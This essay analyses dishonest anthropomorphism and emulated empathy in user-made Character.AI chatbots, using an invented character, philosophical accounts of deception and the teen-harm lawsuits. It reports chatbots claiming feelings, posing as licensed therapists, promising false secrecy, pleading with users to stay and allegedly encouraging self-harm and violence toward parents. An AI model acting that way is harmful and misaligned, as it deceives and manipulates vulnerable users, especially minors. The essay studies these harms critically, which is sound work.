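# Dishonest anthropomorphism and emulated empathy in user-created chatbot characters

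## Anthropomorphism, empathy and how users create chatbot characters

Dishonest anthropomorphism is human-like design that leads people to false beliefs about what a machine is, can do or feels. It takes an unusual form on platforms where users write chatbot characters for one another. A user-created character is a persona that one person writes and a language model plays, often for many other people. The model is an AI system that writes the character's replies by predicting text that fits the conversation so far. Character.AI, founded in 2021 by the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, is the best-known such platform. Its characters range from Dumbledore and Elon Musk to invented husbands and flatmates, and they often tell users that they love them, understand them or have missed them. Whether such a statement deceives anyone, and who is to blame if it does, depends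 partly on where the words come from and partly on how the reader understands them.

### What users perceive and what designers build

Anthropomorphism, in its basic sense, means that a person sees human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, in something that is not human. Many writers also use the word for design that encourages this. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 robot studies from 2000 to 2020 that found seven different definitions, although the studies most often gave none. Axelsson and Shevlin propose keeping "anthropomorphism" for what the user perceives and using "anthropomimesis", from the Greek word for imitation, for the humanlike features the developer builds in. People who write about "dishonest anthropomorphism" use the word in the looser sense, since they are criticizing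 the design.

Distinguishing users' perceptions from a product's design helps to assign responsibility for what users believe. A man who decides that his vacuum cleaner is sulking is mostly responsible for that belief himself. If the manufacturer makes the machine complain in a sad voice whenever he leaves the room, the belief follows from the design, and the manufacturer bears some responsibility. Axelsson and Shevlin make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, for whose beliefs a designer may be responsible even when the product imitates people only slightly. They also consider the objection that perception depends so heavily on design that the distinction has little use. They answer that designers need to know which cue produces which perception before they can choose cues sensibly. Perception also doesn't always match design, because people anthropomorphise very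 crude machines, and heavy-handed imitation can strike them as fake.

Chatbots imitate people to different degrees. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, picked out keywords and turned them into therapist-like replies. Axelsson and Shevlin class it as "weak" anthropomimesis, human-like only on the surface, and class products such as ChatGPT as "robust", because their output resembles human thought and behaviour much more closely. A Character.AI character adds a name, a face and often a life story to a language model of the robust kind. It doesn't fit the scheme well, because the scheme assumes one designer and one user. On Character.AI, the company builds the system, and another user, usually a stranger, designs the person it imitates.

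### Recognising a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish affective empathy, which means responding to another person's state with a corresponding feeling, from cognitive empathy, which means accurately understanding that state, with or without the feeling. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, point to research on people with psychopathic traits, who react weakly to others' distress but can still work out what others think and feel. People can therefore recognize a feeling without sharing it. Fabes, Martin and colleagues note that the comparison with machines is limited, because people with these traits have a reduced capacity for emotion, whereas a language model has none.

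A system emulates empathy when it detects a person's emotional state and replies as if it understood or cared. A chatbot detects mood from the word choice, hedging, abruptness, repetition and sentence length in a person's text. The model's training data contain vast numbers of passages in which these signs appear alongside names for emotions, and the model produces the kind of text that usually accompanies such signs.

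Fabes and colleagues list five ways a reply can make people feel understood. If a user writes that a job interview went badly, the system can name the disappointment, rephrase the user's account, say that anyone would feel this way, mention the preparation the user described last week, and match the user's casual tone. It can do all of this without feeling anything. A designer can write instructions that forbid all five, and users will find the result cold, but the model will still be able to detect users' emotions because it learned to do so in training. Fabes and colleagues analyze companion apps rather than run an experiment, and they do not try to settle whether such replies count as empathy.

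### How a creator makes a character

Creators on Character.AI start shaping a character's emotional style by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) documents its fields. Creators must supply a name and a greeting that opens every new conversation. They may also add a tagline that helps other users find the character, a description, and a longer definition that sets out the character's history, manner and sample dialogue. The table shows the five fields with entries for an invented character, Callum.

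| Field | Status | Limit in characters | Entry for Callum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Required | 20 | Callum |
| Tagline | Optional | 50 | He always waits up for you |
| Description | Optional | 500 | Callum is 26 and lives alone above a closed cinema. He has nobody but you. |
| Greeting | Required | 4,096 | The door opens before you knock. "You came. I thought I'd be on my own again tonight." |
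| Definition | Optional | 32,000 | Gentle, shy and lonely. Devoted to the user. Remembers small things. Hates goodbyes and never hides what he feels. |

The creator can also choose a picture, a voice and up to five tags, and can hide the definition from other users. Characters can be public, unlisted or private. The default is public, so Callum is available to everyone unless the creator changes the setting. The creator can also tick a checkbox to have the AI vary the greeting for each new chat, which makes the opening line only partly the creator's work.

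The company's prompt for the definition begins "What's your Character's backstory?", and the form also has a prompt for how the character would describe themselves. This wording encourages creators to imagine someone with a past before they have typed anything. Many creators instead put a whole family or classroom into one chatbot. The platform screens entries for forbidden words, but not reliably. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose text called it a "pedophile", reported it, and could still find it several months later.

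To learn whether all these texts reach the language model, the same researchers made 90 versions of one test character that differed only in the age they gave, and asked each version how old it was. Forty versions gave the age as 21 in a single field, with ten versions each for the tagline, description, greeting and definition. Of these, 39 answered correctly and one refused to answer, so even the tagline influences the replies. The other 50 versions contained conflicting ages. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the number of conflicting ages grew, the character became more likely to give an age that appeared in none of the fields. The test shows that the model can depart from its creator's text, but because it covers only one simple fact, it does not measure how strongly a phrase like "devoted to the user" shapes an hour of conversation.

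When a user sends a message, the platform gives the model the text the creator entered in the form, together with the conversation so far, and the model predicts a continuation one word or piece of a word at a time. The process repeats with each new message, on a slightly longer text. Fabes and colleagues, describing companion apps in general, stress that the persona is only text in an editable file. A chatbot with an elaborate life story and one with no name can run on exactly the same model, and neither the story nor the conversation changes that model.

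### Who writes the goodnight message

Suppose a user has talked with Callum for an hour, then types that it is late and says goodnight. Callum answers, "Goodnight. I'll lie awake missing you until you come back."

The creator named the character Callum and made him lonely, devoted and averse to goodbyes. Those choices make a wistful answer likely. But the creator didn't write the phrases "lie awake" or "missing you", and may never learn that Callum used them.

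Those words come from the model's training. Developers first train a language model on enormous quantities of human writing, in which lonely and devoted people often say similar things at bedtime. They then adjust the model towards replies that human raters prefer. Fabes and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) on five general-purpose assistants, in which raters, and the scoring models that imitate them, sometimes rated a well-written reply that confirmed the user's beliefs above an accurate one. They infer that this training tends to make models warmer and more agreeable in general. The inference is plausible, but it goes further than the experiment, which tested beliefs rather than affection and did not involve user-created characters. It also fits one exchange in the 90-character test, which quickly took on intimate undertones after a researcher asked a character its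 age.

The platform's share is less visible. The company chooses the model, decides how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, sets the filters that can stop a reply, and displays the result under Callum's name and picture. On apps that send scheduled messages, the company can also schedule a "good morning" for the next day. Software outside the model runs a timer, then instructs the model to write the greeting. To the user, it may look as if Callum decided to write.

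The creator, the model and the platform each shape Callum's reply, and their contributions are easier to see when only one changes at a time. If the creator rewrites Callum as a brisk ship's cook and keeps the same model, the character will probably say goodnight and mention breakfast. Using a different model for the original Callum will change the wording and perhaps the intensity. A platform rule against claims to have a body could remove the line altogether. The user also shapes the reply by typing the farewell it answers.

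Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons, because they see the finished reply but often cannot read the character's definition. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, users disagreed about whether the platform, the creators or the users themselves should be held responsible for unwanted replies.

Callum has no bed, and the model computes nothing for this conversation until another input arrives. The same character may be saying goodnight to other people in the meantime. In the words of Fabes and colleagues, there is no continuing subject who "waits, misses, anticipates, or cares". The platform may store the conversation, which lets the model continue it in the morning, and a user can easily take that continuity as a sign that Callum had been thinking of them.

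### One company-made companion instead of many characters

The company Luka released Replika in 2017. It is a companion app, meaning that its maker markets it for friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Luka supplies the companion and each user customises one for private use, so no stranger writes its definition or greeting. When a Replika generates a message such as "I missed you", Luka is therefore answerable for the system and most of the persona, and the rest of the persona comes from the user's own settings.

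Much of the research on emotional attachment to chatbots concerns Replika. It is relevant to Character.AI where the two services share a mechanism, such as a language model's tendency towards warm replies. It is less useful for understanding what happens when another user has written devotion, jealousy or a medical degree into a character's profile.

### How many people use these characters

Estimates of Character.AI's size vary with date and measure. In a complaint of 8 January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put it at more than 20 million monthly active users. In a sworn court declaration of 13 October 2026, the chief executive gave a lower figure of about 12 million, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the platform (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The company began restricting open-ended chat for minors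 in October 2025, but the declaration does not specify whether its figures date from before or after that change, so the two numbers do not establish how far use has fallen. Another court filing lists about 163 million current and past users. State attorneys general claim that the company's data cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (reported in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

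Kieserman and colleagues cite a statistics website's figure of 18 million characters, and collected the texts of 5.8 million themselves in 2025.

Time on the platform has direct commercial value. Rijo reports that advertising brought in about $2.5 million of the company's $5.3 million revenue in August 2026, which did not cover its costs. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October and kept the service running while it looked for a buyer (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On 2 December, the Character.AI Team named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder and said the platform would continue to operate (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs court approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the sale is expected to be completed around the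 end of the month. The new owner could change any of the platform's settings.

### Play and fiction

Many people use these characters to make stories. Kieserman and colleagues studied 2,468 character texts and 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities, and concluded that the usual account, in which users seek companionship, misses two prominent uses. One is romantic or intimate roleplay with plots much like those of romance novels. The other is narrative exploration, in which the user and the chatbot build a story together in a particular setting. People have long written both kinds of scene together on LiveJournal, Discord and fan-fiction sites.

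The evidence is limited because a character's text records what its creator wanted from the chatbot, not what happened in anyone's chat, and people who post on Reddit may differ from those who do not. An interest in fiction also does not rule out a troubled attachment, and the researchers gathered another 830 posts from a forum about "addiction" to the platform and from keyword searches on the same subject. Still, the findings suggest that not every declaration of love on Character.AI is an attempt to pass off a machine's feeling as real. A user writing a romance with Callum can read "I'll lie awake missing you" as dialogue, as they would in a novel, while a user who has come to depend on Callum may take it as a report of how he feels.

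## When a simulated feeling is dishonest

A user who takes Callum's goodnight as a report of how Callum feels is probably mistaken. That alone doesn't make the goodnight dishonest, since people often misunderstand honest statements. Some years before Character.AI existed, researchers thinking about household robots began to work out what else dishonesty would require.

### Robots that seem to look away

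*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five privacy principles for designing home robots. The other four were to collect little data, state what the data are for, limit their use, and give people continuing feedback and a say. The journalist Wendy Grossman heard academics discuss the idea at a law conference and describes the problems behind these principles in *Block that metaphor* (2018). Unlike a phone, a robot can move through the house and collect data in every room. It may have sensors that people don't know about and so can't guard against, such as a thermal camera that sees through walls. People also expect of a human-like machine what they expect of other people, and may confide more than they would if they understood the situation.

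In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher retells an example from Kaminski and colleagues in which a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. The person reasonably relaxes, because a human who looks away has stopped watching, and the design exploits that inference.

In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) developed the idea into a taxonomy that links types of dishonest anthropomorphism to the harms they can cause. As Danaher summarizes their argument, human-like features trigger social expectations automatically, before people have thought about what the machine can do. Someone with bad intentions can then use those expectations to watch or manipulate people. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they work differently from a human.

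A chatbot can cause both harms without a robot's body. Suppose a user tells Callum about an affair, and Callum replies, "This stays between us." The user judges the risk as if confiding in one shy young man above a cinema, but the company may keep the whole exchange on its servers. Or suppose Callum pleads whenever the user tries to leave. People feel they should stay with a friend who is upset, and the plea can trigger that feeling even though no friend is there. Grossman also mentions robots that could detect tiny involuntary reactions, which people assume go unnoticed. A company that analysed months of messages for signs of mood would likewise learn more than a user expects a pen friend to notice.

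One suggestion at the conference Grossman attended was to worry about abuse instead of dishonesty, partly because all interface design steers people to some degree. This is somewhat persuasive for chatbots, because Callum's pleading would be objectionable even if the user knew exactly what he was.

### Feelings a machine lacks and abilities it hides

The averted eyes conceal an ability that the robot has. Callum's goodnight displays a feeling that, as far as anyone can show, the model lacks. Danaher thinks that critics of dishonest anthropomorphism, including Leong and Selinger, tend to run the two together. On his definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and when this serves some ulterior end, either the robot's own or someone else's. He names three kinds of deception, to which Callum can supply examples:

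- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the machine. Callum tells the user that the last bus has gone when it hasn't.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the machine lacks. Callum says that he will lie awake missing the user.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or state that the machine has. Callum promises secrecy while the platform stores the chat.

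A robot's false statement about the bus is wrong or excusable for the same reasons as a person's, so Danaher spends little time on such cases. He argues, more controversially, that a robot's displays of feeling usually aren't deceptive. Nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, so Danaher's partner can judge whether he loves her only from what he says and does. He argues that facts about biology don't override such evidence, since nobody doubts the feelings of people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like other adults. He concludes that if a robot's affectionate behaviour is complete and consistent enough, people are justified in treating the affection as genuine. This position, which he calls "ethical behaviourism", is about what counts as evidence of a feeling and leaves open what a feeling ultimately is.

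Superficial signs are not enough to pass the test. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but describing a person's clothes and following them round the room is better evidence that it can. A robot that expresses affection and then acts against its owner's interests is a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent. Sherry Turkle, to whom Danaher is responding, rejects this approach. In her view, "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

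Callum does badly even on Danaher's generous test. Danaher was writing about robots with bodies, which can do things like fetch a blanket. Callum produces only text, so he can't do most of what people do for those they love. Danaher would call such affection incomplete rather than false. Callum's promise to lie awake does worse, since it describes something he never does. His consistency is also hard to judge. Callum may be devoted in every conversation, while the same model, playing a villain for another user, says it despises them. The test doesn't specify whether to examine the character or the model, a choice that hardly arises for a robot with one body and one personality.

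Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, objects that behaviour alone cannot show whether someone is faking. He imagines that A's partner, B, behaves lovingly in every way but refuses to marry, so A decides that the love is fake. In one version, B then agrees to marry but behaves less lovingly, and A now believes in the love. In another, A leaves, and B treats a new partner exactly as B treated A, including refusing marriage, but the new partner has no doubts. The same behaviour leads to opposite verdicts because people judge by what they think explains it. Musiał notes that Danaher, replying to earlier critics, accepted that people may infer the best explanation for behaviour but still regards behaviour as sufficient evidence.

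This objection is especially strong in Callum's case. When a human partner behaves lovingly for years, the best explanation is usually love. Anyone who knows how Character.AI works would instead explain Callum's behaviour by the fact that a stranger typed "devoted to the user" into a form and the model continued the text to match.

Ordinary people also seem more bothered than Danaher when a machine expresses feelings it lacks. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three short stories. In the first, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home. In the third, a robot helping a shop worker carry a couch says it will feel "really sore tomorrow", which worries her so much that she tells it to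 stop. Participants rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least, which fits Danaher's ranking. They rated the lie about the husband and the remark about soreness as similarly deceptive, but generally approved of the lie and not of the remark.

Only one story represented each kind of deception, so the difference may come from the stakes rather than the kind of deception. Sparing a woman fresh grief is a better excuse for deceiving her than making friends at work. Still, the robot that says it is sore closely resembles Callum, because both claim to have a body in order to form a bond.

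### Whose purpose the goodnight serves

Danaher judges concealment much more severely. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as buying something in a shop, and "thick" ones, such as family and friendship, in which people owe one another loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the expectations of friendship, and Danaher thinks it shouldn't escape them by pointing out that the friend is a machine. If the robot secretly works against its user, he calls that a betrayal. He also rejects the reply that the robot was only being loyal to its manufacturer, because the user is the one who shares experiences with it. On this account, it is worse for a chatbot to promise falsely that "This stays between us" than to say "I'll lie awake missing you."

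The two can be connected, however. Danaher proposes asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters on behalf of the better-looking Christian. Roxane, who receives them, falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. Callum's messages may also serve more than one party, since his creator may have wanted a sad romance, while the company has a commercial interest in the user's return. If the company tuned the model to produce wistful goodnights because they bring people back, the line would meet Danaher's definition of deception, because people don't expect a tender farewell to be a way of raising usage figures. If it didn't, an ulterior motive is harder to find, and the goodnight may be merely melodramatic.

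### Weak and strong empathy

In *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, Bakir and McStay (2024) distinguish between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing, reading and profiling people's states and interacting with them on that basis. Strong empathy also includes fellow-feeling, solidarity, being present with someone, and responsibility towards them. A company emulates empathy when it uses weak empathy to create the appearance of strong empathy.

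This division resembles the one psychologists draw between understanding a feeling and sharing it, but it is broader because it also covers responsibility. A friend who says "I'm worried about you" takes on an obligation, so the user can expect a call the next day and resent it if none comes. Callum can produce the sentence but can't accept the obligation, whatever turns out to be true about machine consciousness. McStay and Bakir make a related point in a guest post about the AI companies Anthropic and Hume, warning that software can mimic strong empathy without human accountability behind it. McStay (2025) allows in *Emulated Empathy* that AI systems may have some functional aspects of empathy, but maintains that they differ fundamentally from people.

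Bakir and McStay answer no to the question in their title. They begin with deception between people, where many ethical traditions excuse white lies and nobody objects to an actor pretending to be a prince. They then accept deceptive signals in AI partners for two purposes. The first is to make an interaction work better for the user. For example, Apple's voice assistant Siri says "uh-huh", and people thank it although they know it has no feelings. The second is to entertain people who know the signals are simulated.

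Bakir and McStay's list of unacceptable uses is longer. It includes exploiting loneliness or guilt and leaving people unsure whose interests a system serves. It also includes reflecting a user's own attitudes back as if someone else had independently come to share them, a problem they take from the philosopher Mlonyeni. A user who is convinced that all her friends are disloyal might hear from Callum that he has always thought so too, and count this as a second opinion. Bakir and McStay ask for particular care with children but don't want to ban imaginative play, since children have long treated toys as alive. How bad a deception is depends partly on whether it causes distress, whether the user can easily see through it and whether anyone has explained it.

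Bakir and McStay, who went on to study Character.AI in 2025, recommend that a system be honest about what it is, which includes not feigning mental states or producing first-person reports of subjective experience. They also recommend safeguards so that human-like cues don't mislead people or reduce their autonomy. Read strictly, the honesty rule forbids Callum's goodnight. But they add that honesty may be balanced against enjoyment, and the test they propose is whether there are real-world consequences or any risk of confusion about what the partner is.

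That test gives different results for different readers. The line passes for an adult who is writing a romance with Callum and knows the feeling is simulated. It fails on both counts for a lonely thirteen-year-old who cancels plans so that Callum won't be alone. A public character can say the same sentence to both, so a creator can't follow this advice merely by choosing better words. The platform would have to know something about who is reading, or write for the reader most likely to misunderstand.

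Other writers on the ethics of human-like chatbots share the concern about deception. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 ethics-oriented studies from 2021 to 2025. Most focused on risks, though some argued that human-like chatbots can support well-being, autonomy or inclusion. The reviewers found little empirical work that connects the effects of particular cues to practical advice, so arguments about what chatbots ought to say have little evidence to draw on about which phrases do harm.

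### When a claim has no basis

Critics often object that chatbots claim feelings "without basis", which can mean either that the claim is known to be false or that nobody has adequate grounds for making it. Chatbot characters make both kinds of claim, as well as some that are partly true.

| What a character might claim | What would make it true of the chatbot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 26 and I live above a cinema." | A body, a date of birth and a home | None outside the story |
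| "I'm a licensed therapist." | A licence that an authority issued to the speaker | None |
| "I remember your interview." | Access to earlier messages about it | Partial: the platform can supply the text |
| "You've changed me." | A lasting change in the speaker | Partial: stored notes may change, but the model does not |
| "I'll lie awake missing you." | A sleepless night and a feeling that lasts through it | None for the night; no good evidence for the feeling |

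The claim about change depends on a distinction Fabes and colleagues draw for companion apps. A long relationship changes the person "constitutively", through changes in the nervous system, but changes the companion only "configuratively", in its editable files. A user can correctly notice that the companion has adapted but would be wrong to conclude that it has come to care.

Claims to have a body, a past or a licence are false as statements about the chatbot on any theory of mind. Imagining that Callum is 26 does a user little harm, but a claim to be a therapist is more dangerous because the user may act on it outside the story, for example by taking advice about medication.

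Claims to feelings are different because philosophers and scientists haven't settled whether an AI system could have experiences. Callum's words don't help to answer that question. If the creator replaces "devoted to the user" with "can't stand the user", Callum will probably claim to be glad when the user leaves, even though the underlying model is the same. The two claims can't both be reports of how the model feels about that person, and nothing in the text shows that either is. Denials are equally poor evidence, since a character defined as an unfeeling robot will say that it feels nothing.

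Researchers might find better evidence by looking inside the model for patterns that behave somewhat like emotions, for instance by influencing what the model does across many different situations. Such a pattern would be relevant to the general question, but it would not show that the model experiences anything, and it would be even weaker evidence for the feeling expressed in the goodnight. To support that, the pattern would have to concern this user and last through the night, when the model is computing nothing for the conversation.

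Danaher would reply that we should err on the side of including too many beings in our moral concern. That is a reasonable argument against being cruel to a machine that might suffer, but it doesn't justify a company letting its product tell people that it is suffering because of them. Someone who is unsure whether a statement is true has reason not to assert it, particularly when the listener may change their evening plans because of it.

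Calling the goodnight a lie would be odd, since no one involved needs to believe it is false. Danaher discusses an account of deception by the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that offers better terms. They count "bullshitting", or reckless disregard for the truth, as a form of deception, and "pandering" as bullshitting that flatters a particular audience. Callum's line fits "pandering" quite well, if people expect the truth in that conversation. Isaac and Bridewell hold that different conversations have different norms, and in a story nobody expects the storyteller to have really lain awake.

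### The fiction defence

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, give the most developed version of this defence, although they go on to argue that it doesn't excuse companies. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe with props. When children play doctors, they might treat a cup as a stethoscope. A novel is also a prop. Its text makes it true in the story that Dostoevsky's Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader can weep over him without believing that he exists. Similarly, a chatbot's text can make it true in the story that Callum is lying awake. The user may be touched, and may even feel guilty about going to bed, without believing anything false.

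Some users describe their experience this way. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend named Leo and said, "I don't actually believe he's real". Another person, who used a chatbot that imitated someone who had died, wanted to pretend for a little while that it was really him. Character.AI has displayed a notice that everything characters say is made up. These individual testimonies show that affection for a chatbot isn't always a sign of delusion, but studies of users are needed to establish how common this attitude is.

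Voinea and colleagues, however, describe chatbots as "leaky" fiction because their design weakens the boundary between the story and the user's life. Myshkin's story is the same for every reader, while a chatbot's story adapts to what the user reveals about a real job or marriage. A novel has chapters and an ending, but a chatbot is always available, in a window that looks like the one the user uses to write to friends. A chatbot can also respond to the user's absence, which a novel can't do. In Voinea and colleagues' example, a chatbot tells a user, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". The character is fictional, but the user's silence and their choice about whether to write tomorrow are real.

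Callum's goodnight has the same structure. "I'll lie awake" is part of the story, but "until you come back" refers to something the user will actually do or not do. Closing a novel in the middle of a tragic scene hurts no one, even in the story, whereas closing the app makes Callum suffer in the story. This makes his goodnight more like a request than most fictional dialogue.

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* extends the objection to "partial deception", in which a machine draws emotional and social responses from people who know that it is a machine. We hesitate to hurt it and begin to care for it, and we aren't always willing participants, because we may not notice the effect. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher summarizes, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. They think that emotional cues affect people directly, rather than through beliefs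 about what the machine feels, and that this need not involve deception if no one holds a false belief.

Damiano and Dumouchel seem to have the stronger argument about the word. If moving readers who know they are reading fiction counted as deceiving them, every good novel would be deceptive. But their answer leaves most of the ethical problem unsolved. An emotional cue can pressure someone who isn't mistaken about anything, as charity appeals and tearful relatives do. The fiction defence can show that Callum isn't dishonest towards a knowing user, but he could still be manipulating that user. The defence fails for a user who believes him, and for any claim the user relies on after the story ends, such as a medical qualification.

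### Who answers for it

Voinea and colleagues also use the comparison with novels to assign responsibility. By their modest standard, people are answerable for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, but he couldn't know how each reader would take it, and after publication he could do nothing about it except issue a revised edition. The developers of an online game can watch what players do and issue an update. An AI company has less control over individual sentences than a novelist or a game developer, since users and the model produce them together, and this might seem to make the company less responsible.

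Voinea and colleagues reject that inference. A company can monitor conversations as they happen, detect recurring kinds of harm, and quickly change the system for everyone. They cite Replika, whose maker reduced the chatbot's capacity for erotic roleplay after reports that it was sexually harassing users. It is enough that the company can foresee that some users will become dependent on a character, even if it can't predict which ones, especially when its own design choices make it harder to tell fiction from reality. They accept limits to this argument, because monitoring tools misread sarcasm and context, and some harms are unforeseeable. If serious harm keeps recurring despite precautions, they think the company may have to restrict or withdraw the product.

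This reasoning creates a problem for a character that promises secrecy. Monitoring lets a company protect users, but a friendly character can hide the company's ability to monitor them. The company can protect users without deceiving them only if it watches for danger and makes sure they know that it does.

Voinea and colleagues discuss companies and users, not people who write characters for strangers, but their two conditions extend to creators fairly easily. Callum's creator could foresee that a character written as a lonely man who hates goodbyes would make it hard for users to leave, and could edit the definition at any time. But the creator can't see how a particular user is responding, change the model, or interrupt a conversation that has gone wrong. The creator's responsibility is therefore real but limited, somewhat like a novelist's. It is greater when the creator writes something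 obviously harmful. Someone who gives a character a psychologist's licence has written the false claim themselves and can see the danger without knowing anything about language models.

A simulated feeling may be dishonest even if nobody meant to deceive. Bakir and McStay define deception as leading others to believe what the deceiver does not, which fits a person who sets out to fool someone. They also report Amanda and Noel Sharkey's view that a robot deceives people who come to believe it loves them, even if nobody intended this. On a platform where a creator, a model and a company together produce the words, strictly requiring intention would often mean that nobody counted as having deceived the user. Asking what each party could foresee and change avoids this problem.

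Users also bear some responsibility. An adult who asks Callum to beg them to stay, and enjoys it when he does, has helped write the scene and can hardly claim to have been tricked. Children bear less responsibility, as does anyone who never had a fair chance to recognize the fiction. Letting creators hide a character's definition counts against the platform, because a user who wonders why Callum seems so attached to them may be unable to read the line that makes him act that way.

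## The Character.AI case: how claimed feelings can lead to conflict and danger

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, asked a federal court to hold the company behind Character.AI liable for what one of its chatbot characters had said. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida at 14 after months of conversations on the platform, many of them with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Two Texas families sued in December, with the same lawyers. The plaintiffs' court papers describe in unusual detail how affectionate or sympathetic characters might contribute to serious harm, but they give only one side, and the parties settled before a trial could test their claims.

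### What the families alleged

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged several wrongs, including defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Garcia (2025) later told a Senate committee that the character had presented itself as a romantic partner and, falsely, as a psychotherapist. She also found a journal in which her son wrote about Daenerys as though she were a real person, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) by the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to represent Garcia.

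Her lawyers treated the characters' human likeness as part of the defect. The forum post *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI* quotes their argument that the company gave its model human traits so that customers would perceive it as more human than it is. They said the company didn't have to do this and did it because it was more lucrative. This is close to a legal version of the charge of dishonest anthropomorphism, though it concerns the whole product rather than any one line of dialogue.

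The Texas families filed their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on behalf of J.F., aged 17, and B.R., aged 11. J.F.'s mother alleged that his mental health declined rapidly after he started using the app. She alleged that characters contributed to his self-harm, talked him out of seeking help, turned him against his parents and his church, exploited him sexually and practised psychotherapy on him without a licence. One character allegedly told him that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his time online. The families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. Doe (2025), a mother whose account closely matches J.F.'s case, told the Senate that her son is autistic and described what happened to him as online grooming and psychological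 abuse.

The Texas lawyers had a legal reason to say little about the people who write characters. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. In the complaint, the lawyers therefore presented the company as the provider of the content and argued that it alone programs and controls the characters. The claim of sole control is overstated, because the age test by Kieserman and colleagues showed that creators' text influences the replies. The families also alleged that the system disregards what creators specify, and the same test partly supports this.

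### Four risks in the platform's design

In *Move fast and break people?*, Bakir and McStay (2025) assess Character.AI's design alongside the Garcia suit and identify four risks they consider relevant to the safety of vulnerable users.

It can be hard to separate roleplay from real life on Character.AI, because users play a part in the story and type both their lines and news from their own lives into the same box. The model receives the same words whether "I can't come tonight, my sister is ill" is part of the story or a fact.

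An AI model without enough constraints may also play "edgy" characters, such as bullies, criminals or jealous lovers. On Character.AI, the other person in the scene is usually the user, so a villain's threats are usually directed at the user rather than at another fictional character, as they would be in a novel.

Detachment from reality develops more slowly than a misreading of one line, which the next line can correct. Someone who spends every evening with Callum may come to care more about Callum's fictional life above the cinema than about what happens at school. Setzer's journal may be an example of this detachment.

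Dishonest anthropomorphism and emulated empathy confuse users about the character's feelings rather than about events. A user can know that there is no cinema and still believe that Callum cares about them. A notice saying that the story is invented may not change that belief.

Bakir and McStay acknowledge that companions can have benefits and call for rules that balance innovation with safety. They worked from a complaint that no court had tested, so their paper is better evidence of how this design could cause harm than of how often it does.

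Particular chatbot replies expose users to these risks. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose causes and effects for potentially harmful traits, which they gathered from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. They cover any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, and present the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

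### Characters that need the user

Suppose Callum says he hasn't eaten since the user last logged off. The user feels protective, then responsible, and may stay up late or cancel plans to look after him. Knox and colleagues call this trait a "propensity to engender protectiveness".

One Replika user said they had come to feel that their companion's existence depended on their conversations. The companion had said she would be alone without the user, who worried about what would happen to her if the conversations ever had to stop. The user knew she was a program but still felt guilty, and had avoided her for about a day because they found it hard to face her. Knowing that a chatbot is a program evidently doesn't always remove a user's sense of obligation to it.

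An experiment that Knox and colleagues cite gives stronger evidence of cause. Researchers asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot, which voiced a fearful objection to some of them, chosen at random. Those people left the robot on more often than the others did, and many gave compassion as a reason. One brief meeting with a physical robot is very different from months of text messages, but the experiment shows that a machine's plea can change what people do.

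In interviews for *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a man called John described feeling guilty because he often fell asleep too early to tell his AI companion about his day. Lisa, a student who regards ChatGPT as a friend, felt guilty about ordering it to summarize an article because she was treating a friend like a tool. She didn't describe ChatGPT making any plea. Friendly conversation may be enough to create a sense of obligation, which a character's claims of loneliness could intensify.

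### Characters that take the user's side

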